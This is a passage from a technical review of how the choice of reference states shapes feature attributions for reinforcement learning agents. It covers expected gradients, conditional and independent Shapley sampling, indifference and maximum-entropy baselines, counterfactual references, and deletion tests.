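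The closest evidence comes from teams of language models, where researchers remove a whole member:

- *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) replaces the member's message with an empty action and reruns the turn.
- *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks the member.
- *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) allows an empty action, a mask or the output of a fixed reference model. It replays the original conversation up to the missing member's first turn, and the remaining members then write new messages.

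Rewriting the later messages matters because they may repeat what the missing member said. An agent's notes can repeat a tool result in the same way. If the agent has already written "only two seats are left" in its notes, deleting the seat count from the search result removes very little of that information. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) handles a similar problem by removing a model from all its roles, including as a judge of other models' proposals and in the shared memory.

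Deletion isn't always possible. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that some pipelines stop working without an intermediate agent. A program may also reject a tool result that lacks a required field. In these cases the user needs a placeholder, and should check that the model treats it as missing information rather than as an answer.

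## Does comparing with many states remove the choice?

Comparing a decision with many states spares the user from finding a single neutral one, and limits how much one odd reference can distort the explanation. But the user still has to choose which states to compare with, and that choice can change the explanation just as much.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced a path-based method for this, called expected gradients. It computes integrated gradients from each reference state in a distribution D and averages the results:

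EGᵢ(x) = average of IGᵢ(x, x′) over reference states x′ drawn from D

A full integral for every reference would be slow. In practice, the computer draws a random reference x′ from D and a random α between 0 and 1, calculates

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

and averages this over many draws. Each draw needs only one gradient, so 200 gradients can cover 200 references instead of 200 points on one line. The price is random error. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the attributions take more gradients to reach the correct total than they do with a single reference.

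That total is f(x) minus the average output over D. If D contains only one state, the method estimates ordinary integrated gradients. With a broader distribution, it explains the difference between f(x) and an average output rather than between two particular cases, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out for financial forecasts. The agent may never produce that average output. For example, if an agent brakes fully in half the reference states and not at all in the other half, its average braking force is 50 percent, even if it never brakes at that level.

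The main advantage of expected gradients is that features rarely get zero credit by coincidence. With many references, a feature is guaranteed zero credit only if it has its observed value in all of them.

Erion and colleagues also compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 synthetic-data tests of whether a method finds the features that matter. Expected gradients did better on 17, but mostly by small margins. In one test it scored 3.73 and integrated gradients 3.67, while a random ranking scored 0.03. The tests hid features by replacing them with averages, resampled values or estimates from the other features. This may favour a method whose references also come from the data.

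Shapley values can use many references too. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that filling in absent features from randomly drawn reference states gives the same result as computing Shapley values separately for each reference and averaging the values. KernelSHAP works this way, and its users call the reference states "background data".

Erion and colleagues say their method "avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline". Three of them later asked in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* whether they had "simply postponed the problem", because someone still has to choose the distribution D.

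### What an average can hide

Averaging the attributions from many reference states can give a different result from using the average state as the reference, as the braking agent with two logged states showed. Suppose an agent is driving in the centre of its lane, and its braking output equals its distance from the centre in metres. In half of the reference states it is 1 metre too far left, and in the other half it is 1 metre too far right. The output is 1 lower in the centre than in any of these states, so expected gradients attributes −1 to the car's position. But the average of the reference states is also in the centre, so using that average as the reference attributes zero to position.

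Suppose we instead explain the agent's steering, which is +1 (to the right) when the car is too far left, −1 when it is too far right, and zero in the centre. For a car in the centre, position gets −1 compared with the left-hand references and +1 compared with the right-hand ones. These cancel out, so expected gradients also gives position an attribution of zero, although position is the only thing that affects the steering.

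Merrick and Taly found this problem in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from inputs including the hour and the temperature. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the average attribution was 47 for temperature and only 3 for the hour. Yet the hour had the largest attribution, positive or negative, in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. Presumably the hour raised the prediction compared with quiet hours and lowered it compared with busy ones.

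They recommend checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the average. They also give a 95 percent confidence interval for the average:

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the attributions) / √(number of references)

With 100 references, the interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Using more references made the average more precise, but it was still misleading. Since a narrow interval doesn't show that the average is a good summary, reports should include the spread as well as the interval.

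Merrick and Taly also tried grouping together references that give similar attributions. They did this for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The person they chose was highly educated, but the model gave them a low chance of earning that much. Three of the five features were:

| Reference people | Share | Average prediction | Marital status | Capital gain | Education |
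|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Group A | 55.3% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group B | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.21 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Group C | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Group D | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.70 | −0.06 |
| Group E | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.47 |

Education raises the prediction compared with group B and lowers it compared with groups C, D and E, but seems irrelevant on average. Capital gain, the profit from selling investments, matters a great deal compared with group D but nearly disappears from the average. More than half of the references are in group A, where the model's predictions are similarly low and there is almost nothing to explain, so they pull every average towards zero. An agent that spends most of its time cruising on a motorway could have the same problem if someone asks why it is cruising.

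### Choosing the population

The hypothetical agent whose preference for braking is 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × gap shows how the explanation depends on which states the user draws from. It is travelling at 15 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres. Because its policy is a weighted sum, only the average speed and gap of each population matter. The averages for visited states are the ones used earlier, and I have made up those for the replay buffer and the states without braking. (A replay buffer is a store of past experience that many agents learn from.)

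| Reference states | Average speed (m/s) | Average gap (m) | Speed's credit | Gap's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the trained agent visits | 20 | 50 | −1.0 | +4.2 |
| Replay buffer, including early crashes | 10 | 20 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| All speeds up to 40 m/s and gaps up to 200 m, equally likely | 20 | 100 | −1.0 | +9.2 |
| Visited states where it did not brake | 22 | 70 | −1.4 | +6.2 |
| Visited states where it did not brake at about 15 m/s | 15 | 60 | 0 | +5.2 |

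Speed counts in favour of braking only when the references come from the replay buffer, because the agent drove slowly early in training. The credit assigned to the gap ranges from 1.2 to 9.2 across the reference populations. Drawing more states from any of these populations would not bring the explanations closer together.

Drawing each feature evenly from its whole range gives a lot of weight to rare or impossible states, though it may look like the most impartial option. When Merrick and Taly did this with the income model, capital gain got an attribution of −0.79 and no other feature got more than 0.04 in either direction. The person had no capital gain, and neither did over 90 percent of the people in the data. But a number drawn this way is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference had a capital gain. For a pendulum agent, drawing the cosine and sine separately would mostly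 produce pairs that match no angle.

Merrick and Taly prefer to choose references to fit the question being asked. To explain why a student got a B+, for example, they would compare the work with A− submissions instead of with everyone's. They tested the idea on a rejected high-income applicant, using a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Income, credit score and debt ratio each got an attribution of 0.00 when they compared the applicant with all applications, and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they used only accepted applications. The number of recently opened accounts was the main reason for the rejection in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

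The equivalent for an agent is a contrast set such as "states where it did not brake". This set suits the question of why the agent braked, but it can include empty roads, distant cars and slow driving, so the attributions may vary widely from one reference state to another. Restricting the set to states with similar speeds makes the question more precise but leaves fewer logged states.

Selecting references by the agent's action doesn't give credit to features the policy ignores. If it rains more often when the agent brakes but the policy ignores rain, the gradient for rain is zero everywhere, and so is its attribution.

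### How many states are enough?

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many background states KernelSHAP needs for trained agents. They used six simulated control tasks, one landing a spacecraft and the others making robots swim, hop, walk or run. The agents observed 8 to 27 quantities and controlled two to eight motors or engines.

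For each task, they recorded ten episodes of the trained agent, which gave about 1,700 states for the spacecraft and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to between 1 and 1,000 background states by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and uses each group's average. They then explained the agent's actions in 1,000 other states. Since nobody knows the true attributions, they measured error as the difference from the result with 1,000 background states.

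With random sampling, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of background states, so halving the error took about four times as many states. Clustering gave smaller errors. For the spacecraft, their fitted curves were

- sampling: error ≈ 0.53 × N^(−0.53)
- clustering: error ≈ 0.54 × N^(−0.83)

in units of the standard deviation of the agent's actions. At 100 states, this gives errors of about 0.046 for sampling and 0.012 for clustering. The advantage was smaller for a four-legged robot, at about 0.030 against 0.017. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, while computing the Shapley values could take hours.

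Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five background states are often enough. Their criterion, that the error should be well below the standard deviation of the attributions, is fairly lenient. With five randomly sampled states, the fitted error for the spacecraft is still 0.23, which could easily change the order of two features with similar attributions.

It is less clear that clustering is generally better than sampling. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) tested ways of choosing background data for ordinary prediction models on more than 50 datasets, and say clustering often leads to higher errors. They used a different kind of clustering, which picks a real record from each cluster instead of an average. They prefer kernel thinning, which selects real records that together resemble the full dataset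 as closely as possible. It often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many records.

Kernel thinning may also be safer for agents that observe flags or categories, because the average of a cluster can be an impossible state, such as one with half a car. This is a risk even if cluster averages give a small error in tasks with mostly continuous measurements. The spacecraft's observations include two flags for leg contact, but Engelhardt and colleagues did not examine whether the cluster averages were realistic states.

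These studies test how many states to use and how to select them from a larger set, but not which larger set to start from. Engelhardt and colleagues always drew their states from the trained agent's own episodes. Their small samples came close to the result for that larger set, but starting from a replay buffer or a set of states without braking could have led to a different result.

They also checked whether the features with the largest attributions mattered most to the agent's performance, by replacing one observation at a time with its average and running 100 episodes. In the swimming task, performance fell much more for features with large attributions (a correlation of −0.91). In the hopping task there was almost no relationship (−0.04), because replacing any single observation made the robot do badly. When they trained new hopping agents without one observation, most performed nearly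 as well as the original. A feature can therefore be crucial to a particular agent even if the task doesn't require it.

### Averaging over what the agent might have seen

Unlike the references discussed so far, the one used by Beechey and colleagues depends on which features are known. Their framework is built on conditional sampling, which averages only over states that match those features.

Suppose an observer knows the values of some features, C, but not the others. Beechey and colleagues define the probability of action a as

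μ(s_C, a) = average of π(S, a) over visited states S that match s on the features in C

where π is the agent's policy, s is the explained state and s_C is the part of it that the observer knows. States that the agent visits more often count for more. Beechey and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate Shapley values.

The agent's average behaviour is the best guess when no features are known, and this result extends to any set C of known features. Of all policies that use only the features in C, μ deviates least from the agent's real policy, π. Any remaining difference between μ and π shows how much reproducing the agent's behaviour depends on the unknown features.

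Besides placeholders, they considered and rejected training a new agent on fewer features. That agent might fail to learn a stable policy, and if the original agent was not optimal, the new one might behave quite differently. Both approaches would require changes to training, so neither can explain an existing agent.

### The arrow and the distance

In the road-sign example, the car follows the arrows, turning right at the 10-mile sign and then left at the 2-mile sign. It visits each junction equally often. We want to explain the right turn.

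If the observer knows nothing, the probability of a right turn is 0.5. If they know only the arrow, just the first junction matches, so the probability is 1. If they know only the distance, again just the first junction matches, and the probability is also 1. The arrow's Shapley value is therefore

½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The same calculation gives the distance 0.25. This holds even if the car's policy reads only the arrow, because knowing the distance is enough to predict the turn.

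KernelSHAP's approach, independent sampling, keeps the known features and fills in the rest from a randomly chosen state, whether or not they fit together. If only the distance is known, it keeps the 10 miles and adds a right arrow half the time and a left arrow the other half. A policy that reads only the arrow then turns right with probability 0.5, so the distance gets no credit:

| | Conditional sampling | Independent sampling |
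|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the arrow known | 1 | 1 |
| Only the distance known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the arrow** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for the distance** | 0.25 | 0 |

Independent sampling never gives credit to a feature the policy doesn't read. But it requires knowing what the car would do at a sign that points left and says 10 miles, and no such sign exists. We know what the car would do here only because we assumed that the policy ignores the distance. For a trained network, such a sign would be an off-distribution state.

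Expected gradients also gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0 for this policy. Half of the references are identical to the observed state and contribute nothing, and the other half each give the arrow a credit of 1. The method never combines one sign's arrow with the other's distance, but the line between the two signs includes a point where the arrow is halfway between left and right.

A second car that reads only the distance would make the same turns as the first. Conditional sampling gives both cars the same explanation, because it uses only their behaviour in states they visit. Independent sampling distinguishes them, but only by testing them on impossible signs. Conditional sampling therefore suits a user who wants to know which information would let someone predict the turn, but it can mislead a user who wants to know which input the policy responds to.

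Merrick and Taly give an invented example where this matters. A model recommends hiring every man and no women, regardless of whether applicants can lift heavy objects. In the applicant pool, all the good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, conditional sampling gives 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability, so the model appears to use both equally. Independent sampling gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting ability. With conditional sampling, an agent that relies on something it shouldn't could similarly appear to rely partly on something harmless.

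Beechey and colleagues accept that conditional sampling can credit features the agent doesn't use, but they consider this a minor problem because neural networks usually make some use of every input. They think impossible states are worse, since an agent's responses to them are hard to interpret. They leave the choice to the user. However, if a network used the distance only very slightly, conditional sampling would still split the credit equally between the arrow and the distance, so the problem isn't limited to features the network doesn't use.

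Continuous measurements cause another difficulty. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of the observed values occurs only once in the data, knowing any one of them identifies the state. All n features then get the same credit,

[f(x) − average output] / n

whatever the model does with them. In a log of the pendulum agent, exact matching would therefore give about a third of the credit each to the cosine, the sine and the angular speed in almost every state.

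In one demonstration, a model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but conditional sampling gave credit to the other seven as well. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. One remedy is to accept records that nearly match, but the attributions changed depending on whether "nearly" meant within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, so the user still has to choose how close a match must be.

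### Making the calculation practical

Conditional sampling takes a lot of computation, because an agent with 36 features has about 69 billion possible sets of known features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that uses neural networks to approximate the results.

One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities when some features are hidden, with a special value replacing each hidden feature. This avoids the usual problem with placeholders because the network trains with them, while the agent stays unchanged. Different states can become identical once some features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities over those states, which is μ. A second network learns the Shapley values from these predictions, and a final correction makes the values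 add up to the right total.

They tested this on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and gets clues after each guess. In a small version with eight features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact answers. The networks' mean squared errors fell below 0.01, which is low but would still allow typical errors of nearly 0.1.

Larger versions had up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The networks stabilized after roughly a million training updates, and larger games needed hardly any more. But exact attributions are infeasible to compute for these versions, so a stable result doesn't show that the networks' attributions are correct. The attributions did look sensible in one example, where the guesses that were enough to narrow down the code got most of the credit, while an earlier, redundant guess and the unused rows got almost none.

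A simpler version of FastSVERL skips the first network. When the second network needs an average over matching states, it uses one randomly chosen match instead. The errors average out over training. In the small game, this version halved the total training time and was about as accurate as training on exact averages.

Beechey and Şimşek regard continuous observations as an open problem, because even a large log contains few states close to any given state. A network can fill the gaps by treating similar states alike, but its training then determines how similar they have to be. This would probably bring back Sundararajan and Najmi's question of what counts as a match, and make it harder for the user to see.

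They also tested states from the agent's replay buffer, which is useful when new experience is hard to collect. The error, measured as the difference from an explanation based on the final agent's own states, was higher than with states visited by the final agent. Giving more weight to stored actions that the final agent would be more likely to take narrowed this gap but did not eliminate it. The population of states therefore matters for a trained agent, though the replay buffer could still be the right choice for someone who wants to compare a decision with everything the agent has experienced.

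## Can the agent itself show which state is neutral?

All the references so far depend on someone's view of which observation values are empty, typical or realistic. A user can instead start from the agent's output and search for a state where the agent has no preference. One clear advantage is that the explanation stays the same if a designer moves a feature's zero point and adjusts the network to match, because the states where the agent is undecided move too.

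### Searching for indifference

Suppose we want to know why an agent braked instead of keeping its speed. Let f be the score for braking minus the score for keeping speed. The agent is indifferent between the two wherever f(x′) = 0, and a computer can look for such a state near the observed state x by minimising

f(x′)² + λ × distance(x, x′)²

The policy's weights stay fixed, and the search changes only x′. A small λ makes the search put indifference first and closeness second.

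With more than two actions, a tie between two of them isn't enough to show that a state is neutral. For example, a driving agent could give braking and keeping speed a probability of 1 percent each in a state where it is almost certain to change lanes. *FRInGe* suggests a stricter target, in which the two chosen options tie for the highest probability.

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, let the user decide which output counts as neutral. They define the neutrality value as the threshold at which the user would change their decision. For a bank that refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds 0.5, the neutrality value is 0.5. Since infinitely many inputs usually produce that output, they add a rule for picking one.

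### Five indifferent states for one decision

The hypothetical agent whose preference for braking is 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × gap is indifferent whenever the gap in metres is twice the speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, its preference for braking is 2.2. Every indifferent reference therefore leaves the same total of 2.2 to explain, but the split depends on how the user picks the state:

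| Rule for picking the state | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Speed's credit | Gap's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| Nearest to the observed state | 6.2 | 12.4 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Nearest, with each feature divided by its range | 13.5 | 27.0 | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Nearest to the average visited state | 24.0 | 48.0 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
| Izzo and colleagues' rule | 28.6 | 57.1 | −2.7 | +4.9 |

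This agent happens to be indifferent in the all-zero state, which describes a stationary car touching the one in front. An agent's indifference therefore doesn't guarantee that a state is sensible.

Which indifferent state is nearest depends on the units, so choosing the nearest one is still partly arbitrary. Speed gets most of the credit if one metre per second counts as much as one metre. The gap gets most of it if the user first divides speeds by their range of 40 metres per second and gaps by their range of 200 metres.

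The nearest state has another drawback when the policy is a weighted sum. The shortest route to indifference changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so feature i gets

f(x) × wᵢ² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

In the unscaled version, speed gets 80 percent of the credit and the gap gets 20 percent in every state, even if the agent is moving slowly a few centimetres behind another car. The explanation describes the policy's weights and gives almost no information about the situation. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar formula for the last layer of a two-class network, with a reference output of 0.5. In that formula, a concept's credit is the total change in output times a fixed number that depends only on how well the concept lines up with the weights.

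Izzo and colleagues' rule moves all the features together through their usual ranges. If a feature raises the output, it takes the value at quantile p of its distribution, meaning that a fraction p of the values are lower. If it lowers the output, it takes the value at quantile 1 − p. The computer raises p from 0 until the output reaches the neutrality value. If all speeds up to 40 metres per second and all gaps up to 200 metres are equally likely, the preference for braking is

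0.2 × 40p − 0.1 × 200(1 − p) = 28p − 20

which is zero at p = 5/7. This gives the last row of the table.

Such a neutral state provably exists for a single-layer network if every feature has a continuous distribution. A presence flag does not, because it can only be 0 or 1. The rule also uses each feature's distribution separately, so it could pair a cosine with a sine that matches no angle. Applying the rule backwards through the layers of a deeper network produces several references instead of one, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

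The rule was tested on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card customers, some of whom defaulted. As features were removed, only the neutral reference brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. Reaching zero is largely built into the rule, which picks states where the model is undecided. When models were retrained without the features that each method ranked highest, the neutral reference did best on the credit card data, but averaging over the data did best on the artificial datasets.

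### Maximum entropy

Instead of a tie between two actions, a user can look for a state where the agent is as undecided as possible among all of them. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of its action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes the reference

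x′ = the input that maximises H

Tan distinguishes inputs that are uninformative to people, to the data and to the model, and argues that most references are uninformative in one of the first two senses. A black image looks empty to a person, but it is highly informative to a network that sorts black images from white ones. The maximum-entropy input depends only on the network, so a single search for it can provide the reference for every decision.

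Tan first tried this on small artificial tables in which only some features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. The references that gave the most accurate explanations were close to those with the highest entropy. But the search only considered references that repeat one value across all features, which would make little sense for a record of speeds, gaps and flags.

The results on images were mixed. Tan replaced the features that each explanation ranked as important and measured how much the network's uncertainty rose. With a simple network on handwritten digits, the maximum-entropy reference scored 0.321 and the next best scored 0.274. With a larger network on colour photographs, it scored 0.445, slightly below random noise at 0.451. The test probably favours the maximum-entropy reference, because the test also uses the maximum-entropy input to replace the features.

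An agent may have no realistic state in which all its actions are equally likely. A well-trained driving agent in the right-hand lane should never be as likely to steer off the road as to stay on it. A search that only maximises entropy would then find either a state where only some actions are equally likely or a state unfamiliar to the agent. Tan's formula does not restrict the search to realistic inputs.

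*FRInGe* searches for a neutral state by changing the observed image step by step until the network's prediction is roughly uniform, then adds up the gradients along that route. The search needs a penalty that keeps neighbouring pixels similar, because otherwise the changes look like speckles. A driving record has no equivalent of neighbouring pixels, so the penalty wouldn't carry over. The search can also stop before it reaches a uniform prediction. The attributions then add up to the difference in the network's output between the observed image and the stopping point, so checking their sum would not reveal the problem.

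Entropy is even less suitable for continuous actions. A steering policy typically outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over angles, and the entropy of that distribution depends only on the spread. The state with the highest entropy could therefore be one where the mean action is a hard left turn. In many such policies the spread is the same in every state, so every state has the same entropy.

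A simple safeguard is to search the agent's logged states, which really occurred, instead of all possible inputs. The user can choose among the logged states where the two best actions have nearly equal scores, although a confident agent may have very few of them.

### When the agent normally does nothing

Equal action probabilities are a poor definition of neutral for an agent that rarely acts. Suppose an emergency system brakes with probability 0.001 in ordinary traffic and 0.9 in the state we want to explain. A state where it brakes with probability 0.5 is already alarming, perhaps because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb.

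With two actions, the difference between their scores is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of braking. This difference is −6.9 in ordinary traffic, 0 at indifference and 2.2 in the observed state. An indifference reference therefore accounts for only 2.2 of the 9.1-point rise from ordinary traffic to the observed state. If the pedestrian is present in both the indifference state and the observed state, the attribution may give the pedestrian no credit.

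The user can set Izzo and colleagues' neutrality value to 0.001, but then the user, not the agent, has decided what is normal. Many quiet roads also produce an output of 0.001, so the user still has to choose one as the reference state.

### Learning the values that make the explanation simplest

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use the model's output differently. They look for reference values that let them describe the model with as few interactions as possible. An interaction is an effect that appears only when all the features in a group are present, such as the effect of a car being present, close and slow. Its size is

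U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the output when the features in T have their observed values and the rest have their reference values. The chosen reference b minimises

Σ (number of groups S with |U(S)| > τ), summed over many inputs

where τ is a small threshold. Counting every group would take too long, so in practice they penalise the effects of small groups.

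Their example is the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, where the output is w. With reference values of 2 and 3, the output is a single interaction of size w, and each feature gets a Shapley value of w/2. With reference values of 1 and 1, the same output is the sum of four terms: a constant of 2w, −4w for x₁, −3w for x₂ and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values are then −w for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

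On 100 artificial functions, Ren and colleagues' method found the intended reference values about 98 percent of the time. In another test, the learned references gave correct Shapley values for every feature, while zeros did so for 83 percent of features and averages for 73 percent. But the correct answers were defined by the same principle of simplicity that the method uses, so the tests show that the search works, not that the simplest description is the right one.

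For the invented agent with preference −1 + p × max(0, v − d), a good reference under this principle is no car, a very long gap and a stationary agent, provided the log includes some empty roads. Changing any one or two of these features to their observed values leaves the output at −1, and the agent brakes only when all three change. The Shapley values for the decision at (1, 1, 3) are therefore 2/3 each. Integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the gap with the same reference, so a reference learned for one method may not suit another.

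The agent also isn't indifferent in this learned state, because its preference there is −1. Both approaches use only the agent's output, but they identify different states as neutral.

### A healthy version of each patient

A counterfactual reference is a version of the observed input, changed just enough to change the decision. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, describe the usual search for images as minimising

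f(x′) + λ × s(x, x′)

where f is positive for the original decision and negative for the alternative, and s measures how different the two images look. They require the change to be meaningful to a person. Otherwise, the search could flip the decision with faint noise that nobody would notice.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) built a separate reference for each patient. They argue that it should contain no evidence of the disease, be medically plausible and stay close to the patient's own image. An all-zero reference can fail because some diseases show up as low values. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, for example, some disorders appear as unusually low pressure. An all-zero reference matches those values, so the region that would worry a doctor gets almost no credit.

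They used two kinds of generator to make these references. One compresses an image into a short code z, which a decoder D turns back into an image. The search is

minimise over z: loss(C(D(z)), healthy) + λ‖x − D(z)‖²

where C is the classifier, and the loss is small when it is confident that the image is healthy. In practice they set λ to zero, started from the patient's own code and stopped when the classifier was 99 percent sure. The other generator adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards a healthy image, without consulting the classifier.

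They tested 80 pressure recordings, 263 chest X-rays with collapsed lungs and 277 brain scans with tumours. In each image, an outline marked the diseased area. They measured the share of attribution that fell outside the outline, and a precision–recall score for how well the most highly credited pixels matched it. The table compares the best standard reference with the best counterfactual one:

| Data | Share outside: standard | Share outside: counterfactual | Precision–recall: standard | Precision–recall: counterfactual |
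|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowing pressure | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brain scans | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The counterfactual references helped on two of the three datasets and made little difference on chest X-rays, where the generated images were only slightly closer to real healthy ones than the originals. Even at best, 60 to 85 percent of the attribution fell outside the outline.

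Averaging over 50 real healthy patients did worse, with 74 to 92 percent outside, so it seems to matter that the reference matches the individual patient. In another test, Geiger and colleagues added artificial tumours to healthy brain scans, so they knew the exact healthy version of each. The explanations gradually got worse as they moved the reference from that version towards all zeros.

These measures partly favour counterfactual references, because a pixel that the generator leaves unchanged gets zero credit even if the classifier relies on it. But this can't fully explain the results. Highlighting only the pixels that the generator changed put 87 to 97 percent of the total outside the outline, so the classifier's gradients must have helped to place credit inside it.

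An agent rarely has an obvious equivalent of "healthy", so the user has to name an alternative decision, such as keeping speed. The reference then shows what would have had to be different for the agent to choose it. Geiger and colleagues' search ends with the classifier almost certain that the patient is healthy, rather than undecided. This helps with the emergency braking system because the reference can be an ordinary road instead of a near-emergency.

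### Connect Four with hidden colours

These searches take the agent as it is. Designers can also train an agent to cope with missing information, so that "unknown" is already a meaningful input when someone tries to explain the agent's decisions. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into seven columns and try to get four in a row.

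Their agents observe the board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark red pieces, blue pieces and empty squares. To hide a piece's colour, the researchers set its entry in the colour grid to zero but left the grid of empty squares alone. The agent can tell that the square is occupied, but not by which colour. It can still work out the legal moves, because in Connect Four these depend only on which squares are occupied. The same method would not work in chess, where legal moves depend on the type and colour of each piece.

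They trained three agents by having each play against itself. One always saw every colour. For the other two, the researchers hid a random share of the colours at each turn, up to half for one agent and up to all of them for the other. They then showed the agents the full board and had them play 1,000 games against a program that simulates possible continuations before each move. They also checked how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent would have chosen:

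| Colours hidden in training | Wins against 500 simulations | Wins against 1,000 | Wins against 2,000 | Perfect moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 91% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79% | 66% | 50% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68% | 47% | 33% | 29 |

Training with hidden colours made the agents weaker even when they could see everything, though the researchers still couldn't beat the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden. As they hid more colours, the agent trained with full information fell towards random play, while the one trained with up to half hidden kept some advantage over random play even when it could see no colours.

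### Can the agents' explanations find the winning line?

Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 boards on which the agent assigned a probability of at least 90 percent to a winning move. The three pieces that the move completes into a line of four can reasonably be treated as the correct explanation, so the researchers checked whether each explanation ranked those pieces highest.

They computed Shapley values by hiding and revealing colours, but for some tests they used only comparisons in which at least half the colours were visible, so that the agent saw only the kinds of boards it was trained on. On at least 75 percent of boards, the Shapley values ranked two or more of the correct pieces in the top three. However, this restriction sacrifices completeness, so the values need not add up to the difference in output between the full board and the hidden one. If an agent's output were 1 with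 at least half the colours visible and 0 otherwise, that difference would be 1, but every piece would get zero credit.

Including boards with more than half the colours hidden made the explanations worse, even for the agent that had trained on such boards. That agent's move probabilities were essentially random on many of them. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that with so little information there is no well-defined best move to learn, and that their training did too little to push the agent towards equal probabilities. Training on a placeholder can therefore make it neutral only if the agent also learns a sensible response to it.

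One proposed remedy is to have the agent learn to estimate its chance of winning, which still has a sensible value, such as 50 percent, when the agent knows almost nothing. Another, for ordinary classifiers, is to add an "I don't know" answer that scores better than a wrong one.

A tournament also compared explanation methods. Each method selected the half of the pieces it ranked as most important, and the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden had to move after seeing only the colours of those pieces. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. Three methods did best: DeepSHAP, which compares activity throughout the network with reference values; Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the usual gradient calculation; and a direct search for the pieces that preserve the agent's move. Plain gradients did worse, and averaging gradients over noisy copies of the board did worst.

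DeepSHAP, Guided Backpropagation and even plain gradients also beat the sampled Shapley values at finding the winning line, so a well-defined "unknown" did not guarantee the best explanations. The tournament did not include integrated gradients, which would have a further problem here. Its straight path from hidden to visible colours passes through boards where every piece is partly coloured, and the agents never trained on such boards. The direct search also produced partly coloured boards. These almost always led to the right move, but rounding them to whole colours sometimes changed the move.

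For path-based attribution, designers would probably also have to train the agent on partly revealed values, or use a path that reveals one piece at a time. In both cases, the explanation describes the agent trained with missing information. The fully informed agent and the one trained with up to half the colours hidden both found 39 of the 41 perfect moves, but they may have relied on different pieces. For an agent already in use, Beechey and Şimşek's separate network is safer because it leaves the agent unchanged.

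## Can a test show which reference is right?

Researchers who compare references usually rely on a deletion test, which has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions for a decision, using one of the references.
2. Rank the features, starting with the one that raised the output most.
3. Remove the top-ranked feature, then the next, and so on.
4. Record how quickly the output falls.

A deletion test removes the top-ranked features first, and a faster fall in the agent's output counts as a better explanation. An insertion test does the reverse, starting with every feature removed and restoring the top-ranked ones first.

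The problem is in the third step. Most policies need a number for every feature, so the tester can only remove a feature by replacing its value. Choosing the replacement is much the same as choosing a reference.

### The replacement decides the winner

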